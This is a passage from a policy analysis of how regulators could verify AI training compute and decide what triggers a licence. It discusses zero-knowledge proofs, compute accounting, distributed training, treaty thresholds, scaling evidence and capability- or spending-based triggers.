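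The commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones, which the commenter thinks rules out checking only a small sample of the run. That goes too far, because an inspector can start in the middle of a run from a saved checkpoint, although the developer has to pay for the storage. It is less clear how much overhead repeatable training adds. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, which is far from prohibitive, but their measurement comes from eight chips in one server.

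Larger models usually also need several chips to share the work of each layer and combine their results. The repeatable settings that the same team tested cut the speed of this communication by 64 to 89 per cent. The team suggests in one part of its paper that the better setting could add 6 to 10 per cent to the total training time, and in another that the chips could hide most of the delay by computing while they communicate. It proposes a custom program that would avoid the slowdown, but hasn't built it. So the commenter's fears look exaggerated for small clusters, but nobody has tested them on a cluster of the size that compute thresholds are meant to catch.

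The commenters' other objection was about false alarms. The author relies on deterrence, reasoning that a single detection is enough to expose a developer who wants to stay undetected. That works only if an alarm is good evidence of cheating. The draft would use AI systems to judge whether a recorded use was forbidden, and they will sometimes be wrong. If the verifier gets used to dismissing false alarms, it may also dismiss one caused by real cheating. This is a serious problem for rules about how people use a model, and the author acknowledges that both sides would need an agreed procedure for tracing each alarm to its cause. It matters less for a compute total, which the verifier can count without judging anyone's purpose.

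### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography might make the sealed facility unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a set of numbers meets a public condition without revealing the numbers. For example, the developer could prove that a given training step, applied to weights and data with published hashes, produces new weights with another published hash. The inspector can check the proof in seconds or less without seeing the weights or the data.

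Sun and Zhang (2023) described *zkDL* as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. It handled models with tens of millions of parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the times reported for later systems, four of which concern training. The developers used different hardware and security levels, so the times are not directly comparable.

| System | What the proof shows | Largest model | Time to produce it |
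|---|---|---|---|
| VeriDP | Training applied the promised privacy protections | 11.2 million parameters | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step was correct | 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
| VFT | One fine-tuning step was correct and used permitted data | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose | 13 billion | 131 seconds per audit for the largest model |

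The VeriLoRA proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the training steps. Each proof for the largest model takes 249 seconds, so proving 10,000 steps would take one chip 29 days, while the training would take less than an hour. Pre-training would be harder to prove, because it changes every weight and the hypothetical base model is nearly 40 times as large. VeriLoRA covers only a form of fine-tuning that changes a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. The zkLLMPoT audit avoids proving each step, but it doesn't show how much compute the developer used.

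Xia and colleagues explain that the proofs are so slow partly because AI chips are built for short, approximate numbers, while proofs use exact whole numbers that can be 256 bits long. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, these values and the related data total 2.9 terabytes, and they fit on one chip only because the program handles the layers one at a time.

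Because these systems use exact arithmetic, they first convert the model to whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The VFT system, described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), therefore guarantees its result only within set tolerances. Proofs of training may also reveal more than developers would like. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they hide the data and weights but usually not the training method, because the verifier needs to know which procedure it is checking. Some of the systems it reviews save effort by proving only randomly chosen steps.

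### A zero-knowledge design for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine sampled proofs with network taps, and claim this could work for the largest models at a cost of 2 to 10 per cent of the training budget. They cite an earlier estimate that the overhead would be about 500,000 times the cost of training.

Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the initial weights, the data and a detailed specification of the training procedure. The specification stays secret, which is meant to protect the model's design. An auditor then chooses random training examples, and the developer performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification, which ties the published hashes to a real computation.

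During the run, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. Taps on the cables between servers separately hash the messages that pass through them. Without the taps, every hash would come from the developer, who could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. The developer also stores the weights from recent steps. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the weights from the last 100 steps take up 81 terabytes.

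The auditor can then pick any step and ask for a proof of randomly chosen numbers within it. The developer repeats the step on ordinary chips and proves only those numbers, which accounts for most of the saving. If 1 per cent of the values in a set are wrong, the probability that 4,605 samples will miss all of them is about 10^−20, by the same formula as before. The proof checks the actual rounded arithmetic of the chips, so it needs no tolerance, but the training has to be exactly repeatable.

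For compute thresholds, the developer declares a maximum number of operations at the start, and each proof adds the current step's operations to a running total and confirms that the total is still below the maximum. Understating the amount of data would be easy to detect. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, about half the steps would use examples missing from the published hash, and seven random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding such a step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only the compute total would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million run. A broader set of checks would cost about $326,000.

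Very little of this exists yet. The slowdown from repeatable training was measured on a model with 7 billion parameters. The figure of 2 to 10 per cent for a model with 405 billion is an extrapolation, and it assumes a faster way to compute the hashes during training. With the slower method in the paper, which adds as much as 3.3 per cent, the upper figure would be 11.5 per cent. The overhead of the proofs is based on estimates of how many operations they need and how fast chips can perform them.

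The team lists 13 unsolved problems and thinks a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. The riskiest problem is proving the backward pass, which nobody has done in zero knowledge for a complete language model using the chips' own arithmetic. The team's first goal is to do this for a model with only one million parameters. If that fails, the team says it would have to redesign the protocol. The paper gives detailed reasons to attempt zero-knowledge verification of frontier training, but it does not yet establish the claim in its title that such verification is possible.

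The design also covers only the pre-training of dense models, and doesn't yet extend to mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. The taps can't capture messages between chips in the same server. For the hypothetical family of models, a verifier could use the design to confirm the 1.2 × 10^26 operations that went into the base model, but would still have to take the developer's word for the other 5 × 10^25, from the teacher-written data and the reinforcement learning.

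## Checking that no compute was left out

An inspector can confirm every step of a declared training run without learning whether the developer left other runs undeclared. The developer could record the base model's 1.2 × 10^26 operations correctly, then use other chips to train a second model that has no passport. The developer could also have used an undeclared run to generate some of the base model's training data, which would make the passport's total too low even if every entry were true.

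The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a state's nuclear declarations are both correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker and colleagues that draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, starts from the same distinction. To show that compute declarations are complete, an inspector has to establish that known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. A developer who wants to cheat will use either known data centres or hidden chips, whichever is harder to check. It could also split a run between the two, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each at, for example, half the overall limit.

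### Balancing the account

Compute accounting deals with the known data centres. The inspector works out how much computing the chips could have done, subtracts everything the developer can show they did, and looks at what is left:

capacity = declared training + declared inference + idle time + unexplained remainder

The developer passes if the remainder is too small for a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the same test as showing that too few chip-hours are left for a violation.

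Suppose the developer owns 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. Over 90 days they provide 216 million chip-hours, which an account might divide as follows.

| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 216 | Chip register and inspectors' own count, multiplied by the hours in the period |
| Declared training (the base model) | 83 | Training transcript, with a sample of segments repeated |
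| Declared inference | 100 | Stored requests and answers, with a sample repeated |
| Idle time | 22 | Electricity meters on the servers, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering |
| Unexplained remainder | 11 | None; it is what remains after subtraction |

At 40 per cent utilisation, the whole cluster could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in this time. The 5 per cent that the developer hasn't explained comes to about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the European threshold of 10^25. The inspector therefore can't rule out an undeclared model large enough to fall under the EU's rules.

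Inference needs the most record-keeping because it consists of a huge number of small jobs. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the requests and answers would cost about 0.01 per cent as much as processing them. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost, since the requests may contain medical records or state secrets. The developer could delete the data after a few days if the inspector found nothing wrong, or large customers could keep their own logs and produce them on request.

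Some AI chips also do non-AI work, such as weather simulation, and this work needs its own entry. Baker and colleagues suggest moving it to ordinary processors or developing separate checks for it. They add that an AI company claiming to spend $1 billion on compute for weather simulations would look suspicious anyway.

### How precise the account has to be

The largest remainder an inspector can accept, as a share of capacity, is the threshold T divided by everything the cluster could have done:

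r = T / (N × H × U × L)

The other letters have the same meaning as in the hardware formula for training compute. For this cluster, r is 3.2 per cent for the European threshold and 32 per cent for the American one. For an owner of a million chips, r falls to 0.3 and 3.2 per cent. It also falls as the period gets longer. Over a full year, the 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations with 0.8 per cent of their capacity, so a regulator would have to carry each quarter's remainder forward instead of starting again from zero.

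The inspector also cannot measure U, the utilisation of the hidden run. A cautious inspector might assume 60 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, which would lower the acceptable remainder for the European threshold from 3.2 to about 1.1 per cent.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to work out how much of the capacity the declared jobs account for. The first divides the declared operations by the best speed the developer could plausibly have achieved. At 40 per cent utilisation, the base model accounts for 83 million chip-hours. If the inspector thinks a competent team would have reached 50 per cent, it accounts for only 67 million, and the other 17 million are added to the unexplained hours. A developer that had secretly reached 50 per cent could have used those hours for another 3 × 10^25 operations, but one that really managed only 40 per cent would come under suspicion for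 being inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest offering such a developer technical help to reach the assumed rate, but they expect considerable uncertainty even with detailed modelling of the hardware.

The second method starts from the electricity the chips used. If P is their power draw in watts and E is the number of operations they perform per joule of energy, then

total operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

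E changes with the number format, the amount of data moving in and out of memory, the clock speed and the temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, and that alone is a large part of the error the European threshold allows. This method also counts recomputed work, which could add 4 × 10^25 operations to the base model's total, four times the European threshold. The inspector could forbid or limit recomputation, but that would make training less efficient.

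The third method compares the chips' power use and network traffic with the pattern each declared job should produce. It works best alongside the first method, because an unexpected pattern might expose a developer that trains faster than the inspector assumed. But developers may be able to fake the pattern, and Baker and colleagues call for research on how easily they could do so.

They conclude that measurements taken from outside the chips suit rules under which a small undeclared share is tolerable. On the figures above, the American threshold might be such a rule for an owner of 100,000 chips, where the account could be wrong by almost a third. The European threshold isn't one for the same owner, and neither threshold is for an owner of a million chips.

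A large remainder would not prove that the developer had cheated. Baker and colleagues would have the inspector first ask for an explanation, then investigate the particular site or job, and finally ask for more intrusive access. In an extreme case, the inspector could demand that the developer switch off some clusters during the investigation, which would be expensive.

### Six layers of evidence

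Since each method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose using several at once. They group the options into six "layers". Each layer, if fully developed, could be used both to check the declared work and to check for undeclared work.

| Layer | What it relies on | How ready they judge it | Work they say remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips that run only approved system software and sign a record of their work | Versions exist but are probably hackable; insecure chips may need replacing | Recognising disguised code and models; stronger security hardware; adoption by chip makers |
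| Network taps | Devices that copy the data passing between chips | Could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | The taps; a way to show from the traffic that nothing else ran; trusted clusters |
| Analogue sensors | Power and similar measurements, plus repetition of sampled work | Could be added to existing chips; some technical problems unsolved | Tests for faked work; better estimates of utilisation and power; sensors; tamper-proof enclosures |
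| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who report violations | Ready to use; effect depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are | None on the main list |
| Interviews | Employees who reveal violations without meaning to | Simple and well established; effect depends on how well people lie | None on the main list |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Well established and possible without consent; hard for other countries to check | None on the main list |

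The list includes no remaining work for the last three layers, partly because it covers only unclassified research. Baker and colleagues also advise against developing better lie detectors, which governments could easily abuse.

The three technical layers need much more money than they have received. Most of the listed problems were getting little or no attention in early 2025. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for work on tamper-proof devices that sit beside AI chips, and announced another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware the following year. By comparison, replacing four million H100s that turned out to have insecure features would cost about $120 billion. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the devices in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

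The personnel layers could start much sooner. Large AI projects involve many people who might notice a violation. The published credits list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. But a developer could give undeclared work to a small, carefully chosen group, and that group could shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, which seems overstated. Network taps and analogue sensors may both depend on trusted clusters to analyse the data they collect, so a flaw in those clusters could undermine both. A small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. The technical and personnel layers support each other better, because tampering with a chip or a meter requires people, any of whom might report it.

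### Inference that becomes training

A passport can be incomplete even when the compute account balances. The hypothetical teacher model needed about 14 million chip-hours, at 40 per cent utilisation, for the training data it wrote. If the developer listed those hours under inference, the entry would be accurate and every repeated sample would match. The inspector would have no reason to suspect that they also belong in the finished model's passport.

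For this reason, Baker and colleagues consider a simple division into training and inference too coarse for most rules. A regulator could ask the developer to separate inference for customers from inference for its own use, and to list which later models were trained on outputs from its own use. The inspector could then look for sampled answers in the declared training data. This would find exact copies but could miss text that the developer had edited or filtered.

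Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. A developer could generate the answers on declared chips, report that work as inference, and then use those answers to update the model's weights on a much smaller undeclared cluster. An inspector who checked only the known data centres would find all their chip-hours accounted for.

### Chips outside the account

The capacity figure covers only chips the inspector knows about, so it misses smuggled or unregistered chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend looking for these by tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, while hidden sites may be hard to find. A search for large buildings could also miss a large training run distributed across many data centres.

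Inspectors could borrow some methods from the IAEA, which examines nuclear facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest similar visits to data centres, along with satellite images and records from companies that supply cooling and electrical equipment. They regard all these measures as supplements, because a determined government could get around them.

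Small collections of chips are even harder to cover without intruding on ordinary users. According to Baker and colleagues, 100 high-end gaming cards have about the same computing power as 33 H100s. A register of every cluster that size would have to track consumer products. This is one reason Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

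### Training spread over many sites

That limit makes sense only if a large training run needs a large cluster. Conventional training needs one because the chips exchange updates at every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each group of chips train separately for a while before sharing a compressed update, so the groups can be in different countries and connect over the ordinary internet.

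*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run in these sources and calls it the largest collaborative pre-training run yet carried out across the globe. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join or leave, and a blockchain system paid participants for useful work. The table compares this run with two earlier distributed runs and two conventional models. The compute totals come from the 6 × P × D formula, and the last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

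| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Many sites | 10 | 1.0 | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience (first run) | Many sites | 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Many sites | 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 | 1.4 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 |
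| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 | 2.0 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and performed about as well as the conventional models of its size. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models' training data differed. One of those models, Llama 2, also dates from 2023, so matching it is weak evidence that distributed training can match the best current models.

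The run would still have needed about 21 times as much compute to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations, and about 210 times as much to reach the American one. Its published batch sizes and step counts imply that no more than about 25 groups took part at once on average, or 200 chips if each group had the minimum of eight. Reaching the European threshold in a few months would take thousands of chips. The run was also not secret, since its organisers recruited strangers in public. However, a government that controlled all its sites could give them faster connections than volunteers have.

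Scher and Thiergart warn that such a government could combine several sites of, say, 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that post-training is especially well suited to scattered hardware. That would affect passports in particular, because the stages after pre-training are the most likely to go unrecorded.

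One proposed defence would limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside, which is fast enough for the text of requests and answers but too slow for training updates. The inspector would need physical access but would not need to see any code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that network limits are "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now be done with a hundredth of the bandwidth.

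A rough calculation suggests that a strict limit could still help. Covenant-72B's groups shared an update every 30 steps and compressed it by a factor of 146. With the same compression, an update for a trillion-parameter model would be about 27 gigabytes. Under a limit of 10 megabytes per second, sending it would take about 46 minutes. If the 30 steps themselves took five minutes, training would run at about a tenth of its normal speed. That would seriously hinder training but not prevent it, and better compression would reduce the delay.

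*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls distributed training the strongest argument against governing AI through compute, and warns that large runs could become much harder to detect within a decade. The evidence so far makes this a serious concern but doesn't settle it. Whistleblower programmes might work better than sensors against distributed training since, as Baker and colleagues note, a very scattered network would probably involve many accomplices.

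### The low thresholds in MIRI's example treaty

How much these gaps matter depends on the smallest training run a regulator wants to catch. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has drafted an example treaty to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require advance approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Developers could use up to 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. People could keep using models from before the treaty, however large.

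MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that a treaty would ideally limit what models can do, but developers learn that only after training, when it may be too late. Compute can be estimated in advance, but nobody knows how much it would take to build superintelligence. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. It therefore sets the ban's threshold below the compute used to train models it considers safe, such as DeepSeek-R1, which it estimates took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

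The limit is also low because algorithms are improving. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year, and it imagines the treaty taking effect one or two years after the proposal. By then, a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that would have needed between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI wrote. The treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, because further improvements would keep weakening the limit. MIRI admits that it is gambling on 10^24 FLOP being low enough.

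MIRI also admits that higher thresholds would be easier to monitor, and says it gave this little weight. The 100,000-chip cluster from the accounting example could perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours and 10^22 in about four minutes. To rule out a forbidden run of 10^24 operations over 90 days, its owner would have to account for all but 0.3 per cent of its capacity, and none of the three accounting methods looks close to achieving that.

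The treaty would require monitoring of clusters with the power of 16 H100s or more, though MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters that small. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach the banned amount of training compute, long enough that someone might notice. That figure implies that the chips run at almost full speed in 16-bit arithmetic; at 40 per cent utilisation, they would need about five years. But distributed training weakens this protection, because ten such clusters working together would need only a tenth of the time.

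A more basic objection, from a commenter on MIRI's proposal, is that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. One H100 could perform that many operations in 27 hours. No inspector could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter argues that governments should not rely on one. MIRI's caution makes sense if the danger is as uncertain as it believes, but a lower threshold doesn't make the chips easier to count.

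### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can account for uranium because it is a physical material with few uses. Baker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the ingredients of AI. High-end chips are fairly specialised and take up a lot of space. Electricity also requires large installations, but almost everyone uses it. Data and algorithms take up hardly any space, so accounting for them would be much more intrusive.

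Chip-hours, unlike uranium, can't be measured again later. When the IAEA finds something ambiguous, it may remeasure a facility's whole stock of uranium, which is slow and expensive but can settle the question. An inspector at a data centre can recount the chips but can't remeasure how much they were used last month, so if the meters failed or the developer deleted its logs, the gap in the account is permanent.

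The comparison fits model weights even less well, because a careful count can reveal that uranium has been stolen, while copying a model leaves the original untouched. The hypothetical base model takes up about a terabyte, half the capacity of a storage drive that Baker and colleagues price at $90. Accounting for the chips could confirm how much compute produced the weights, and might reveal a copy running on thousands of chips, but it would probably miss one running on a few dozen.

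Baker and colleagues accept this limit and concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale. They think secure chips or network taps might eventually show that a model has stayed in its permitted location, for instance if its weights are encrypted and only approved chips can decrypt them. Scher and Thiergart likewise suggest keeping the weights inside a heavily secured and closely monitored data centre. Both ideas require the developer to protect the weights from the start, because accounting for the original data centre cannot recover a copy that has already left it.

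## What should trigger a licence: compute, capability or the developer

Inspectors cannot recover a model once someone has copied it, so a licence is most useful if the developer needs it before training, or at least before the weights leave the data centre. The regulator therefore needs an early way to tell which models require a licence. It could base the decision on the compute used in training, the model's test results, or the size of the company that builds it.

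### How well compute predicts ability

MIRI argues, in support of its treaty, that a developer can estimate compute before training, when there is no model to test. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that outsiders can verify the figure after training, and that a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Erben and colleagues call compute the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before release. They would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability over time.

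These advantages depend partly on how developers improve their models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that while developers relied mainly on scaling up pre-training, regulators could see who was doing so from purchases of chips and energy. Regulators could also roughly predict the next model's abilities from "scaling laws", the regular relationship between compute and performance.

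Two studies from 2026 examined how far that relationship still holds. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a model's score from 50 to 69 per cent.

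Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation in scores. Even within one company, after allowing for release dates, a model at the 10th percentile for efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th to perform equally well. At that ratio, a model trained with 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP could match another from the same company trained with 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. Compute therefore seems useful for identifying the very best models but unreliable for ranking the rest.

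Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, because they had no data on the compute these models use at run time. When they added ten such models as a check, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how high a model could score once its developer has finished fine-tuning it, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know. For each amount of pre-training compute, it gives a score that only 2 per cent of models should exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, this limit was 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 54 per cent on a set of hard maths problems. On four of six tests, the share of the next quarter's open-weight models that stayed below the limit was within two percentage points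 of the expected 98 per cent. On maths, new models repeatedly exceeded the limit.

That is weaker support for compute than it first appears, because three months is short compared with how long a law usually stays in force. The team also drew limits that ignored compute, and the share of models below them was off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 points for the limits based on compute.

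### Better algorithms

Estimates differ on how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that put the gain at two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. That estimate is based on three generations of Meta's Llama models and ranges from no gain to fiftyfold. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses about threefold, as MIRI does. The table applies these rates to a level of ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

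| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of Ho and colleagues' range | 10^25 |
| 2 times | Bottom of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | Barnett | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 50 times | Top of Ho and colleagues' range | 4 × 10^21 |

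A single yearly rate may also mislead. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), gains are much smaller for small models than for large ones. At 2023 levels of compute, 72 per cent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from one change, the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer. If progress comes in jumps like that, a regulator can't schedule threshold changes years ahead.

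The regulator also has to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold over time. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP meant to single out the most advanced models would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^26 after two years. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^24 over the same period, making it more than 200 times lower than the other. The EU's presumption covers models that match the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise its threshold. MIRI's example treaty is meant to limit a fixed danger, so it has to lower its limit or restrict research.

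Limiting compute would do little to stop algorithms improving. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250,000 of the European threshold. If a law had capped researchers at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, they could still have developed about half of the 36 improvements.

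Barnett counted only published experiments, so researchers used more compute than Barnett's count shows, although under a cap they would also have used it more sparingly. The amount of compute used is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, caps of around 10^24 FLOP might slow research by 2028.

### Reasoning and borrowed ability

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely used less compute than that of its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is nonetheless the better model. It scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a gap about as large as a year of progress at the frontier.

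Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI focusing on post-training, the stages after pre-training. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now take $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

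The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 is limited evidence against compute thresholds. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for either model, and GPT-5 probably took more than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. If both GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 exceed a threshold, it makes no legal difference which used more compute.

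Small reasoning models are a bigger problem. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in maths and coding only months after o1's release, yet is unlikely to have reached 10^26 FLOP. Distilled models such as the hypothetical student pose the same problem.

A reasoning model also tends to do better when it has more time to answer, and training totals don't include the compute it uses while answering. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but only 10^24 if it can make repeated attempts or reason for longer. The paper argues more broadly that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. That seems right if it means that training compute alone doesn't settle what a model can do, but Mertens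 and colleagues' results suggest that compute still mattered a great deal, at least before reasoning models became common.

### Testing what the model can do

A regulator that wants to restrict models able to carry out cyberattacks could test for that ability, but the results come late. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous abilities are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the rules, the developer has a reason not to look. This second objection is much weaker if another rule makes the tests compulsory, although the developer could still carry them out badly.

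A poor test is easy to produce by accident, because scores depend on the instructions, the software around the model and the compute it may use. Suppose the student model from the invented family completes a cyberattack task in 5 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 per cent

A developer that allowed only one attempt at each test task would report that the model was nearly harmless, but an attacker could try many times and might need only one success. A capability trigger therefore has to specify how much run-time compute the tester must allow, as well as the score that counts as dangerous.

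Tests also wear out. Ho and colleagues describe a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α how steeply scores rise, and σ an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Far above that point the curve is almost flat, so two models of very different ability may both score close to 100.

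Ho and colleagues get round this by combining many benchmarks, which would let a regulator compare new models with old ones that were tested differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) instead examines the correct answers themselves. Comparing models' correct answers in pairs predicted their ability better than the baseline did, but other methods were less reliable. Both approaches measure general ability, and a model with a modest overall score might still provide detailed information about pathogens, so a licence would need separate tests for each danger.

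### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. Spending also includes experiments, which most counts of a model's compute leave out. Experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

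Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many dangers don't come from any single model. A company might hire a saboteur, let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or run hundreds of small models together, none of which exceeds a threshold. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the firm. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a pill normally gets no riskier after it leaves the factory. Licensing individual models is closer to drug approval, so the comparison with banks is a reason not to rely on such licences alone.

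Ball has since moved to OpenAI, which the proposal would cover, and was its head of strategic futures by July 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

A $1 billion limit would exempt a company that spent $900 million a year, even though it could pay for a training run the size of GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI gives two rough figures for the cost of that run, about $200 million and slightly under $500 million. Lowering the limit would bring in such companies, but also more that pose little risk.

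No spending threshold would deal with weights that have left the company. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* notes that anyone can modify a released model, sometimes very easily, and that the developer may be unable to withdraw it. Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year. Rules for large companies can require them to guard their weights, but those rules don't cover thieves or small companies that fine-tune a released copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that other kinds of regulation still have a role.

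### One model, different answers

Suppose the company that made the student model spends $3 billion a year on research. It releases the weights, and a start-up with a budget of $5 million offers the same model to its own customers. The capability rule here requires a licence for any model that completes at least half of a set of cyberattack tasks, and the student model has a 5 per cent chance of completing any task on each attempt.

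| Trigger | Does the original company need a licence? | Does the start-up? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP, student's own training only | No | No |
| More than 10^25 FLOP, including the teacher | Yes | Yes, if it knows the model's lineage |
| Half the tasks, one attempt each | No | No |
| Half the tasks, up to 50 attempts each | Yes | Yes |
| More than $1 billion in research spending | Yes | No |

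The model is equally dangerous in every row. Conversely, a company could train a model with 10^26 FLOP that fails every dangerous task, and the compute and spending rules would still require a licence.

### Combining the triggers

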